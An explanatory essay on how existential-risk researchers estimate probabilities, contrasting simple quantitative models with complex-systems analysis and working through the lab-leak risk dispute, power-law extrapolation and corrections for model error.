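# Simple quantitative models and complex-systems analysis as grounds for claims about existential risk

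## What the disagreement is about

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Global catastrophe is a broader term for an event that kills or ruins a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity survives. For about twenty years, a small academic field has studied asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence as possible causes of either, and has tried to estimate how likely they are. Its members disagree about the estimates and about what counts as a good reason for saying that something does, or does not, threaten human survival.

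Some researchers want a simple model with a few factors, rough numbers, and a causal path short enough to trace from the first event to human extinction. Others hold that catastrophe emerges from interacting systems that nobody can fully predict, and they accept historical precedents, studies of how failures spread, and hypothetical scenarios as evidence. The two sides have argued most openly over climate change. Economists who add up its expected effects one by one find a total far short of extinction, but those effects reach almost every system that people depend on, so the choice of method greatly affects conclusions about the risk.

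### Why the risk is hard to model

The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that no experiment can verify an apocalyptic prediction, "at least not more than once". Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, start from that remark and survey 67 published probability claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They argue that such claims are shaky mainly because human extinction has no precedent and because the risk of it tends to arise where social, environmental and economic systems interact, which is where modelling is hardest. An estimate can also change the risk, since people who take a threat seriously may act to reduce it.

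Seth Baum, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), adds that any such probability depends on how likely an event such as a nuclear war is and how likely that event is to be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. The historical record is some help in estimating how likely the event is, but it contains no direct data on how likely the worst outcomes are to follow.

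"Probability" has two meanings in this literature. Frequentists estimate a probability from how often an event has happened, so a long enough record of asteroid impacts gives an annual chance of another one. Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief. They start with a prior, which is their belief before seeing the evidence, and use Bayes' theorem to revise it as evidence comes in. Most figures for existential risk are degrees of belief, because there is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

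People who start with different prior probabilities for a catastrophe can still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one person gives odds of 1 to 999 that some process will end humanity this century, and another gives odds of 1 to 9. Both then learn of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the process will end humanity as if it won't. Bayes' theorem doubles the odds for each of them, so the first now puts the probability at about 0.2 per cent and the second at about 18 per cent. In an ordinary science, further evidence would bring their estimates closer together, but little arrives in the study of existential risk, so Beard and colleagues warn that priors carry disproportionate weight.

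### The critique of hazard-by-hazard analysis

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the field's history into waves. The second wave grew up with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. It brought in Bayesian probability, toy models (simplified calculations that keep only a few factors) and expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A third wave followed, partly from disaster studies and environmental science, and its members look for risk in feedback loops and abrupt shifts within connected systems. Beard and Torres caution that the waves are not schools, and that many scholars have moved between them without feeling that their views had changed much.

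The most pointed attack on the older methods came in *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, at Cambridge, who published it again in 2024. They object morally because they think the field has built a minority's hopes for a high-technology future into its definition of existential risk. Their methodological criticism begins with the same definition. Defining an existential risk as one that threatens "humanity's long-term potential" leaves open how much potential must be lost, and how probable and how permanent the loss must be. As a result, they argue, two researchers can apply the definition to the same hazard and reach different conclusions, with no way to settle who is right. Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of what could cause extinction from the ethics of which futures are worth having.

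They also charge the field with equating risk with hazard. Climate scientists and disaster researchers break risk into several components. According to Cremer and Kemp, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change counts hazard, vulnerability, exposure and the risks that responses create. Gideon Futerman (2022), in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, explains the first three terms with a peanut allergy. The peanut is the hazard, the damaging event or thing. The allergy is the vulnerability, the weakness that makes the peanut harmful. Being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. Someone who studied only the peanut would miss most of what determines whether the person dies and most of the ways to prevent the death.

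Cremer and Kemp's third objection is that ranking hazards by whether they could kill everyone favors hazards with little evidence about them, because scenarios in which everyone dies are easiest to construct when little evidence constrains them. They suggest this is one reason the field has ranked AI above climate change. They would ask how much a given process, in a given state of the world, raises the overall likelihood of extinction, and by what plausible pathways, rather than whether it is an existential risk.

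This question is better than the one it replaces because it allows for a cause that contributes to disaster without being sufficient for it. But answering "how much" requires a number, or at least a ranking, and describing "pathways" requires a causal story, so anyone who tries to answer it faces the difficulties of the simple method again. Cremer and Kemp concede that a complex assessment is harder to carry out, but they expect it to be more accurate. Whether it is more accurate became the main point of dispute when the argument reached a wider audience.

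### Futerman's two paradigms

Futerman, who studies how solar geoengineering relates to existential risk, presented the argument at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam in 2022. The talk divides the field into two paradigms, and Futerman describes it as a conversation starter that mostly synthesises other people's work.

In the "simple" paradigm, researchers identify the most important hazards, look for tractable and neglected ways of dealing with them, and treat each hazard as nearly independent of the others. They use forecasts, toy models, thought experiments and well-specified "kill mechanisms". This approach assumes that the future is somewhat predictable. Futerman's main example is *The Precipice*, the 2020 book in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord assigns a probability to each hazard.

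In the "complex" paradigm, the world is a network of tightly coupled systems, and danger comes mainly from the coupling. Researchers look for tipping thresholds and for cascades, in which a failure in one system triggers failures in others. They speak of contributors to one overall risk, whereas the simple paradigm lists separate risks. They also prefer foresight to forecasting, which means they explore several plausible futures without assigning them probabilities. Futerman even says that a good scenario should be so specific that its probability is zero, like that of a single point on a continuous distribution. The scenario is meant to show where systems might fail.

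One of the talk's examples is hard for the simple paradigm to handle. A deadly pandemic spreads only because of international trade. Governments respond by cutting transport, and the cuts combine with climate change to cause famines around the world. Humanity could have survived either stress alone, but together they cause collapse and extinction. Ord and others distinguish direct risks from risk factors, which make direct risks worse. Futerman objects that in a case like this there is no obvious way to draw that distinction.

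Futerman treats the simple approach as incomplete rather than wrong, comparing it to Newtonian physics, which is also incomplete but much easier to make progress with, and calls for both kinds of work. Futerman also admits, with unusual frankness, that the complex picture of the world is "somewhat axiomatic" and that no argument in the talk could fully prove it. As a result, the talk invites listeners to see the world as a fragile network but offers little reason to those who do not already see it that way.

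Futerman also points out that the camps do not divide neatly. Worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves past human control, involves a threshold, a feedback loop and an unknown mechanism of harm. It should therefore belong to the complex paradigm, but people in the simple paradigm hold it most firmly.

Futerman and Ord also define existential risk differently. Futerman uses a broad definition from Beard and colleagues, which includes civilisational collapse and any major catastrophe commonly associated with collapse or extinction. Ord's is much narrower. In the discussion of the talk, he explained that his 0.1 per cent estimate for climate change is the chance of losing almost all of humanity's long-term potential. He would put the chance of a deep collapse of civilisation, from which humanity would in most cases recover, at something more like 1 per cent.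 The definition alone can therefore change one person's estimate tenfold.

### The replies from Ord and Halstead

Ord's main reply was a friendly comment posted under the talk in November 2022. He placed his own work in the simple cluster, agreed that it is good to have both approaches, and thought a fight over which one is right would be misguided. He wrote that any phenomenon can be modelled at different levels of precision, and that there are often levels at which a model is accurate enough and still usable. He starts as simple as possible and adds complexity only to fix a glaring fault. In his view, pointing out that a more complex model is closer to the truth settles nothing, because everyone knows the truth is as complicated as the universe. The added accuracy has to outweigh the lost clarity, lost usability and overfitting, where a model with many adjustable parts matches the noise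 in its data. He thinks it sometimes plainly does, and where he cannot see that, he is content to wait for those who favour the complex model to produce important results.

He then argued that a simple model can yield "crisp insights" that one person can explain to another and other researchers can build on. He thinks a complex model more often improves the intuitions of whoever works with it. Those intuitions are hard to pass on, and a second person cannot check them without spending about as much time with the model.

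Haydn Belfield, another commenter, offered the kind of result Ord was waiting for. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson had studied how island nations would cope with a range of disasters. They found that New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and that it had closed its only oil refinery. Belfield doubted that a hazard-by-hazard analysis would have revealed this, and he may well be right. The finding came from studying a system, food supply, yet it is simple to state and anyone can check it. This suggests that some of the benefit of the complex approach comes from what it leads researchers to examine, and that the models themselves need not be complicated to provide it.

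John Halstead, who had written a long report on climate change and existential risk, said that he could not see what he and Futerman really disagreed about. Futerman, who treats that report as the prime example of the simple approach, suggested that Halstead sees the world as "a bit more understandable than I do", adding "correct me if I'm wrong". Someone with that outlook will want simpler, quantitative models before making "any positive epistemic claim", and will tend to reject analysis built on precedents and general theory.

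Halstead wrote in January 2023, "I'm not sure that there is some meta-level epistemic disagreement." He thought the two sides simply read the climate evidence differently. He said that in 2016 he had worried about climate change more than the average researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but the literature on climate impacts and a fall in likely emissions had changed his mind. In his view, about half an hour of reading is enough to see how biotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, whereas after six years of work on climate change he still struggled to see how it could cause one.

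Halstead's report follows chains from climate change through civil conflict and political instability to war between states, and he reasonably asks what a cascade analysis would do differently. But in the same comment he asked Futerman to set out a cascading process that would end in catastrophe, and Futerman had already said that Halstead wants pathways specified more precisely than the subject allows. The two therefore disagree about standards of evidence.

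Futerman and Halstead may disagree less about the probabilities than their tone suggests. Futerman guessed that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to overall existential risk, and thought it unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Halstead's estimate is very low, and he might accept the low end of Futerman's range. They disagree about whether anyone is justified in dismissing the high end.

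### Four questions that the debate runs together

Much of this becomes easier to follow once one notices that "simple against complex" has been standing in for several choices.

An analysis is simple or complex depending on how many factors and interactions it includes, and quantitative or qualitative depending on whether its answer comes as numbers or words. People in this debate tend to pair simple with quantitative and complex with qualitative, but every combination exists.

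*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the standard simple, quantitative method as breaking a threat into a sequence of steps, giving each step a probability and combining the probabilities. Simple, qualitative work is just as common, such as "Someone engineers a virus and it kills everybody", a short causal chain with no numbers. David Manheim observes in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that scenarios that are "simple to understand and envision" get more attention than tangled combinations of failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most research on AI catastrophe names actors, capabilities and pathways but "remains primarily qualitative", so it gives little help to anyone setting priorities.

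Some work is both complex and quantitative. One example is *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (2025). Another, *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (2025), links political events mathematically to the planetary boundaries, a set of proposed safe limits for the Earth system. It represents a bundle of simultaneous crises as a vector, groups several such vectors into a "syndrome", and compares syndromes by the volume that their vectors span. The method is mathematically explicit, but the volume measures size, and deriving a probability of extinction from it would take a further argument. One commenter who endorsed the message of Futerman's talk asked for this kind of work, including network models and simulations of interacting agents, and urged Futerman to make the programme "testable and quantitative soon". Futerman's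 own scenario exercises, in which experts write diverging storylines about how geoengineering might be governed through various shocks, represent the remaining combination, complex and qualitative.

So a demand for numbers is not a demand for simplicity, and an objection to one is not an objection to the other.

**Positive or negative** concerns what the analyst asserts. Futerman confusingly uses "positive" in two senses in the same comment to Halstead. In the phrase "any positive epistemic claim", a positive claim is any assertion of knowledge, so "Climate change adds almost nothing to existential risk" is a positive claim. Elsewhere in the comment, Futerman contrasts positive claims with negative ones, and a positive claim is one that asserts that a risk exists. The sentence about climate change is negative in this second sense.

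The ambiguity changes what Halstead is accused of. On the broad reading, he wants a model before he will assert anything in either direction, which is a demanding but even-handed standard. On the narrow reading, he wants a model before he will accept that a danger exists, but may need less to rule one out. The narrow usage is more useful. Under it, a positive claim says that something could cause or add to a catastrophe, and a negative claim says that it will not, or that it adds almost nothing. Futerman holds that negative claims need stronger evidence than positive ones, which is a separate thesis that does not follow from the world being complex.

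**Belief or action** is the last of the four issues. A person can be quite sure what to do about a possible catastrophe without knowing how likely it is. Baum argues that a probability is worth estimating only when it affects an actual decision, since an action that lowers a risk and has no downside is good whether the risk is large or tiny. But few precautions have no downside, and Beard and colleagues think numbers are unavoidable once people have to rank threats or trade one against another. Futerman's research subject, reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, is an example. It could limit the damage from warming, but if some other disaster stopped the programme, temperatures would rise quickly. Deploying it and doing without it are both dangerous, so a rule of playing safe gives no way to choose between them.

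## How simple models turn sparse data into a probability

To choose between two dangerous courses, people need some idea of how likely each disaster is, but the worst disasters have no past cases to count. A simple model estimates their probability from things that have happened. One method is to find how the frequency of small disasters changes with their size, then extend that pattern to sizes nobody has seen. Another is to split the unprecedented disaster into steps that have some precedent and multiply their probabilities. Either calculation fits on a page, so a reader who disagrees with the answer can look for the step responsible.

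### Extending a curve beyond the data

The simplest version is frequentist: it estimates a probability from a count of past events, without fitting a curve. Beard and colleagues found researchers using such counts for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, solar storms and nuclear war. Counting still takes judgement, because someone has to interpret the geological record. Existential risk researchers widely cite one estimate for supervolcanic eruptions, but volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic.

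A short record can also mislead. If asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, there is a 67 per cent chance that a century of records contains no strike, in which case an analyst who relied on the count would underestimate the rate. The catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo recommends adding near misses to the record, because asteroids that passed close by are evidence of how often one will hit. Even a very long record cannot include an event that kills everyone, because no one would be left to look back on it.

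When nothing of the relevant size has occurred, the analyst assumes that the sizes of events follow some mathematical distribution, and the estimate depends heavily on which one. Under a power law, the frequency is divided by the same number each time the size increases tenfold. Under an exponential distribution, it is divided by the same number each time a fixed amount is added to the size, so very large events are extremely rare. If 1 disaster in 100 kills at least 100 people under both distributions, the chance that a disaster kills at least 1,000 is 1 in 1,000 under a power law with an exponent of 1, and 1 in 100 billion billion under the exponential. Statisticians say that the power law has a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are much more likely than under a bell curve. Researchers have assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks and an exponential distribution for deaths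 from influenza pandemics, and a record of small events may not be enough to show which assumption is right.

Terrorism is close to a best case for this method because the record is so large. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a dataset of over 13,000 attacks across 50 years, whose death tolls researchers had found to follow a power law. Extending the power law to a death toll equal to the human population gives a probability of about 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take the number very seriously.

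The estimate is sensitive to the exponent because extinction lies far beyond the data. The attacks span about three orders of magnitude in deaths (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and extinction lies about seven further out. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about 32 times rarer with an exponent of 1.5, and 100 times rarer with an exponent of 2. The extrapolation compounds this roughly threefold difference seven times, so changing the exponent by 0.5 changes the estimate about 3,000-fold. The researchers had found that the exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, a range that changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

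This all assumes that the line stays straight. titotal points out that a very slight downward curve would lower the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more. There is also no particular reason to expect a straight line, because the attacks in the record killed people mostly with guns, bombs and, in one case, airliners, and an attack that killed everyone would need quite different means. Data on another 13,000 such attacks would make the exponent more precise but would not show whether it applies to an attack that could kill everyone.

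A smaller extrapolation can have the same problem. The researchers Love and Riley each estimated how often a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 should hit the Earth. After comparing the results, Love concluded only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Extrapolation works better for asteroids, because astronomers can count them and their behaviour does not depend on what people do. It can give a decent estimate of the hazard, but it provides little information about vulnerability since, as titotal says, nobody has comparable data on whether humanity would manage to deflect a large asteroid.

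### Multiplying the steps

A chain of conditional probabilities avoids extrapolating far beyond the data. The probability that A happens and then B happens is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and the chain can have as many steps as the scenario needs. Martin Hellman multiplied four such numbers to estimate the probability of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and analysts often estimate the probability of AI catastrophe in the same way.

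An instructive argument over a chain concerns accidents at laboratories that study dangerous influenza viruses. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for some of this work. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They complained that extensive qualitative arguments from both sides had resolved nothing, and offered an illustrative calculation.

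US records showed 4 accidental infections in high-security laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year, where a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. In simple epidemic models, the chance that such an infection would escape control and spread widely is between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year.

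Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied by a death toll. Past influenza pandemics had infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, and they assumed that 1 to 60 per cent of those infected would die. They first gave the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The multiplication actually gives about 17 million at the low end, and their *Erratum* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) changed the range to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. The expected toll became 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Even 1.6 billion deaths would be a global catastrophe and not an extinction, so a claim about existential risk would need at least one more step, supported by much less data.

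Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory did this kind of research, heard Lipsitch present the figures at a symposium that December and replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". A month later he published *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), which used the same two-step chain and accident records but adjusted each step for the precautions at his laboratory in Rotterdam. He concluded that an infection followed by onward spread would happen there far less often than once in 33 billion years.

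Beard and colleagues put the gap between the two results at over seven orders of magnitude. Because both sides showed their working, readers can see where nearly all of it comes from.

| Fouchier's change to the calculation | Lowers the result by a factor of about | Basis for the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses; the records had none, so he uses "fewer than one" in place of four | 4 | Accident records |
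| Counts by worker, with 10 people in the laboratory where the US average was about 34 | 3.4 | Accident records and local staffing |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | Studies of ordinary influenza vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Studies of the drugs |
| A vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some studies in support |
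| Quarantine cuts the worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 | Assumption that quarantine works |
| The virus spreads less well between people than pandemic influenza | 2 | Assumption |

The factors in the first five rows make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and those in the last three make its spread about 20,000 times less likely. Multiplied together, they reduce the probability of an infection that spreads by a factor of about 40 million. Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, account for five of the seven and a half orders of magnitude in that reduction.

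Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed those numbers. They agreed that the estimate should allow for extra precautions, but called the factor of 10 arbitrary and thought it incautious to substitute a large round number for an unknown one. They thought a 5- to 8-fold reduction in virus shed was more realistic than a 100-fold one, and then only if someone noticed the infection quickly and the drugs worked. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice. Many of the workers behind the 0.2 per cent figure had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the figure was largely the rate of infections that occurred despite those protections.

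Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that seeing no accidents in N years does not show that the rate is below 1 in N. The rate could be as high as 3 in N, since there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. For the 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection, 3 in N is about 0.15 per cent, not far below the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier wanted to replace. The record he relied on is therefore compatible with only a small reduction. It also covered only US laboratories, and Lipsitch and Inglesby listed infections in or from high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan.

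Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, objected that Fouchier had given the risk for one laboratory, while the public bears the risk from all of them, year after year. If p is the chance of an escape from one laboratory in one year, the chance of at least one escape from n laboratories in y years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿʸ. Klotz's *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* (2015) applies this formula to 30 laboratories over 10 years. The chance is 45 per cent at the rate from US records, about 6 per cent at a rate ten times lower, and 0.03 per cent at Fouchier's own rate for infections. Klotz then assumed that one escape in ten would start a pandemic and that the pandemic would kill 140 million people. Even at Fouchier's rate, this gives 4,200 expected deaths over the decade, or 14 a year for each laboratory.

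Klotz was right to assess the risk for the whole field of research, since a risk that looks tiny for one laboratory in one year can be unacceptable across all of them. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* still makes this point. But counting 30 laboratories over ten years multiplies the risk by at most 300, which explains little of the 40-million-fold gap. The 4,200 deaths result mostly from combining Fouchier's figure for infection with the much higher conventional figure for spread. With Fouchier's figures for both steps, the expected toll for all 30 laboratories over ten years falls to about one death.

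Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, made the same complaint about the spread figure and said that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did such work. (By 2017 the count was 14.) He conceded that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available against some of the viruses, and that no biosafety measure could stop someone from stealing a sample.

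### When the steps depend on one another

Election forecasting is a cleaner example of how a chain goes wrong. In August 2015, when Donald Trump was leading the polls for the Republican presidential nomination, the forecaster Nate Silver gave him a 2 per cent chance of winning it. Silver divided the rest of the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each. That made his chance of surviving all six about 1.6 per cent, which rounds to 2.

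Trump won the nomination. Silver later acknowledged that the 2 per cent figure had been far too low, although a single upset does not refute a forecast that allows for one time in fifty. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages. Suppose Silver had thought Trump equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, with a 10 per cent chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is then 50 per cent, as in the original calculation. But a candidate who survives it is probably a strong one, so the chance at the next stage is 82 per cent, and it keeps rising after that. The chance of surviving all six is about 27 per cent.

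The error here is in the inputs, not the multiplication rule. The rule requires the probability that each stage goes the candidate's way *given* that the earlier ones did, but it is very easy to use the probability one would have given at the outset instead.

Fouchier's chain has a similar weakness. The antiviral drugs, much of the reduction in virus given off, and the quarantine all fail together if nobody notices the exposure. In one simulation, an infection had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going undetected. Even if that chance is only 5 per cent and quarantine stops every infection that people notice, the chance of spread is 5 per cent of Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5 to 60 per cent, or between 0.25 and 3 per cent, which is a thousand times Fouchier's range. It is still about 300 times his range if the virus would also spread poorly, as Fouchier believes, and the vaccine has some effect. The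 same precautions also fail when accidents happen outside the laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved infectious material out of the secure area, wrongly believing it to be harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant.

Engineers have better tools for this. A fault tree starts from the failure and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. A Bayesian network goes further and records how the probability of each event depends on the others, so a condition such as "nobody notices" can affect several steps at once. Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks well above toy models for rigour and for handling uncertainty, but say that nobody had yet used one directly to study existential risk. That is not very surprising, because someone has to supply a probability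 for every dependence, and where evidence is sparse, priors dominate the result here too.

### Ranges and single figures

Even when the steps are independent, their errors compound. Suppose a chain has eight factors, as the table above does, and each could be three times too high or too low. If all eight are wrong in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of about 6,600. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and a comparable range for the product is only about 22-fold either way. For this reason, Beard and colleagues warn against multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together, which exaggerates the uncertainty. Lipsitch and Inglesby used that procedure to get their expected toll of 2,000 to 1.6 million. But if the errors share a cause, such as an analyst's general optimism about safety, they do not cancel, and the wide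 range may be justified.

A range is still much better than a single figure, because it is more modest and because it shows the upper end of the risk, which a "best guess" tends to hide. If an analyst thinks the probability of some catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, the overall probability is the average of the two, or about 1 in 2,000. That is five hundred times higher than 1 in a million, which looks like a sensible middle estimate. Almost all of the risk comes from the upper end of the range.

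Writers often report more precision than their inputs can support. In an analysis of 14 institutions over five years, Klotz (2019) applied one method to two sets of accident records. One set gave a 16 to 21 per cent chance of at least one escape into the community and the other gave 68 to 87 per cent, and he could only guess at the reasons for the difference. Yet he later put the chance that such laboratories would start a pandemic in five years at 2.37 per cent, according to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, though the last two digits can't mean much.

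Ranges can also be falsely precise. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from a detailed government-commissioned study, which put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from US research at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. The paper doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year for the world. The top of the range is still fifty times the bottom, because the calculation treats both multipliers as exact. Any range calculated inside a model also leaves out model error, the chance that the model itself is wrong.

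Beard and colleagues found that most methods in their review offer some way to report uncertainty, but that researchers very often don't use it, even when doing so would take little effort. They think the main reasons are reputational, because an author who admits to a wide range looks less credible and one who sets out every step gives critics something to attack.

### Whether rough numbers are better than none

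Beard and colleagues graded ten kinds of method on four criteria. Toy models and extrapolations from data both score Low for rigour, handling uncertainty and usefulness, and High only for accessibility, which measures how easily a small team can use the method. The grades are informal judgements, but the reasons behind them match the cases above, where people with the same records reached very different answers. Beard and colleagues also remark that toy models seem most useful to people who are overconfident about their predictions and about the objectivity of the historical record. In practice, though, the alternative to a toy model is often a guess. Of the 66 sources behind their review, 45 per cent, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

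According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his reply to the review, Baum noticed from the grades that the methods that produce good results are hard to use. Quick calculations are tempting, and their flaws are easy to overlook. Baum also observed that decision-makers often care more about the underlying analysis than the final number. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between quality and ease of use but thought the field could easily improve both.

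Baum's remark about decision-makers points to the best defence of these models, which is that they can show where people disagree even if nobody believes the answer. Before the calculations, one side could say that accidents happen and the other that modern laboratories are very safe, and both could be right. Once Fouchier had to estimate how much safer they were and how much each precaution contributed, his critics could see that most of the disagreement lay in three factors. They could also say what was wrong with each factor, and he conceded that one needed more work. Fouchier preferred not to use numbers, but his paper is a fairly good argument for using them.

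Daniel Rozell of Stony Brook University reviewed the exchange and was less impressed. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), thought that Fouchier's jibe contained a fair criticism. An expected death toll treats a 0.1 per cent chance of 999 deaths as equal to a 99.9 per cent chance of one death, though the two differ ethically and call for different policies. Rozell also found that the parties disagreed about what counts as evidence. Fouchier dismissed the recent mishaps at US government laboratories because they had not infected anyone, and his critics thought they showed how safety procedures fail in general. No formula settles that. Rozell expected a further official risk assessment to produce no consensus, and thought its most useful contribution might be a common mathematical language, since some of the estimates were per laboratory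 and others per worker. (Rozell's own summary repeats the uncorrected death toll, five months after the erratum, so publishing the arithmetic does not guarantee that people check it.)

The official assessment came out in 2016 and ran to 1,021 pages. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated that US influenza and coronavirus laboratories would have an accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, and that about 1 in 250 of these (0.4 per cent) would lead to a pandemic. That percentage is about a twelfth of the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for spread and more than 100 times the top of Fouchier's. The comparison is loose, because the study covered a wider set of laboratories, but it gives Fouchier's extreme figure little support. Gryphon's team doubted that anyone could estimate the absolute risk accurately from the available data. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analyst who had advised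 on the process, told Undark that the team had done a conscientious job and that the result was "essentially unauditable". One of its models was detailed enough to include the volume of air that a duck breathes in a minute. The government resumed funding about a year later with new oversight procedures, and Rozell wondered whether the assessment had been a fig leaf.

The numbers did not settle the policy any more than the qualitative arguments had, but they turned a general quarrel about safety into questions that someone could investigate. This is an advantage of chains over extrapolated curves. Nobody can measure how often terrorists kill a billion people, but Rocco Casagrande, who co-founded Gryphon, has since led a team that watches people at work in real and simulated settings and records how often they spill things or skip washing their hands. He admits that the method will not catch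 the worker who is told to stay at home after an exposure and travels anyway, a behaviour that Fouchier assumed away in one of his factors of 100.

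## When the model itself may be wrong

Watching laboratory workers can improve the numbers in a chain of probabilities, but it cannot show whether the chain is missing a step. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how that possibility affects very small estimates. They point out that when a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Anyone deciding what to do needs the overall probability, which has to allow for a hidden mistake.

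Let X stand for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is unsound". P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is unsound, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is still almost exactly one in a billion. The chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so the total would hardly change if the report had said one in a trillion, or had called the catastrophe impossible.

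The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny. An error term that doubles an estimate of 0.001 per cent would move an estimate of 10 per cent only to 10.001 per cent. A flaw could also mean that the report exaggerates the danger, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. The same reasoning lowers estimates that are extremely close to certainty.

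### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about its inputs. Ord and colleagues think this distinction is too crude because it leaves out mistakes in the calculations and errors in the background science. They divide an argument into theory, model and calculations. To find the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model by deciding which bodies to include and where they are, and then calculates the orbits.

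Each part has failed in serious work:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which supplies extra heat.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
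- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The argument is sound only if its theory and model are adequate and its calculation is correct. If calculation errors are independent of whether the theory and model are adequate, the probability that all three conditions hold is P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

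Ord and colleagues gather error rates from several sources. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000, but one statistical estimate is that they would have retracted between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although they know a mistake can kill. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

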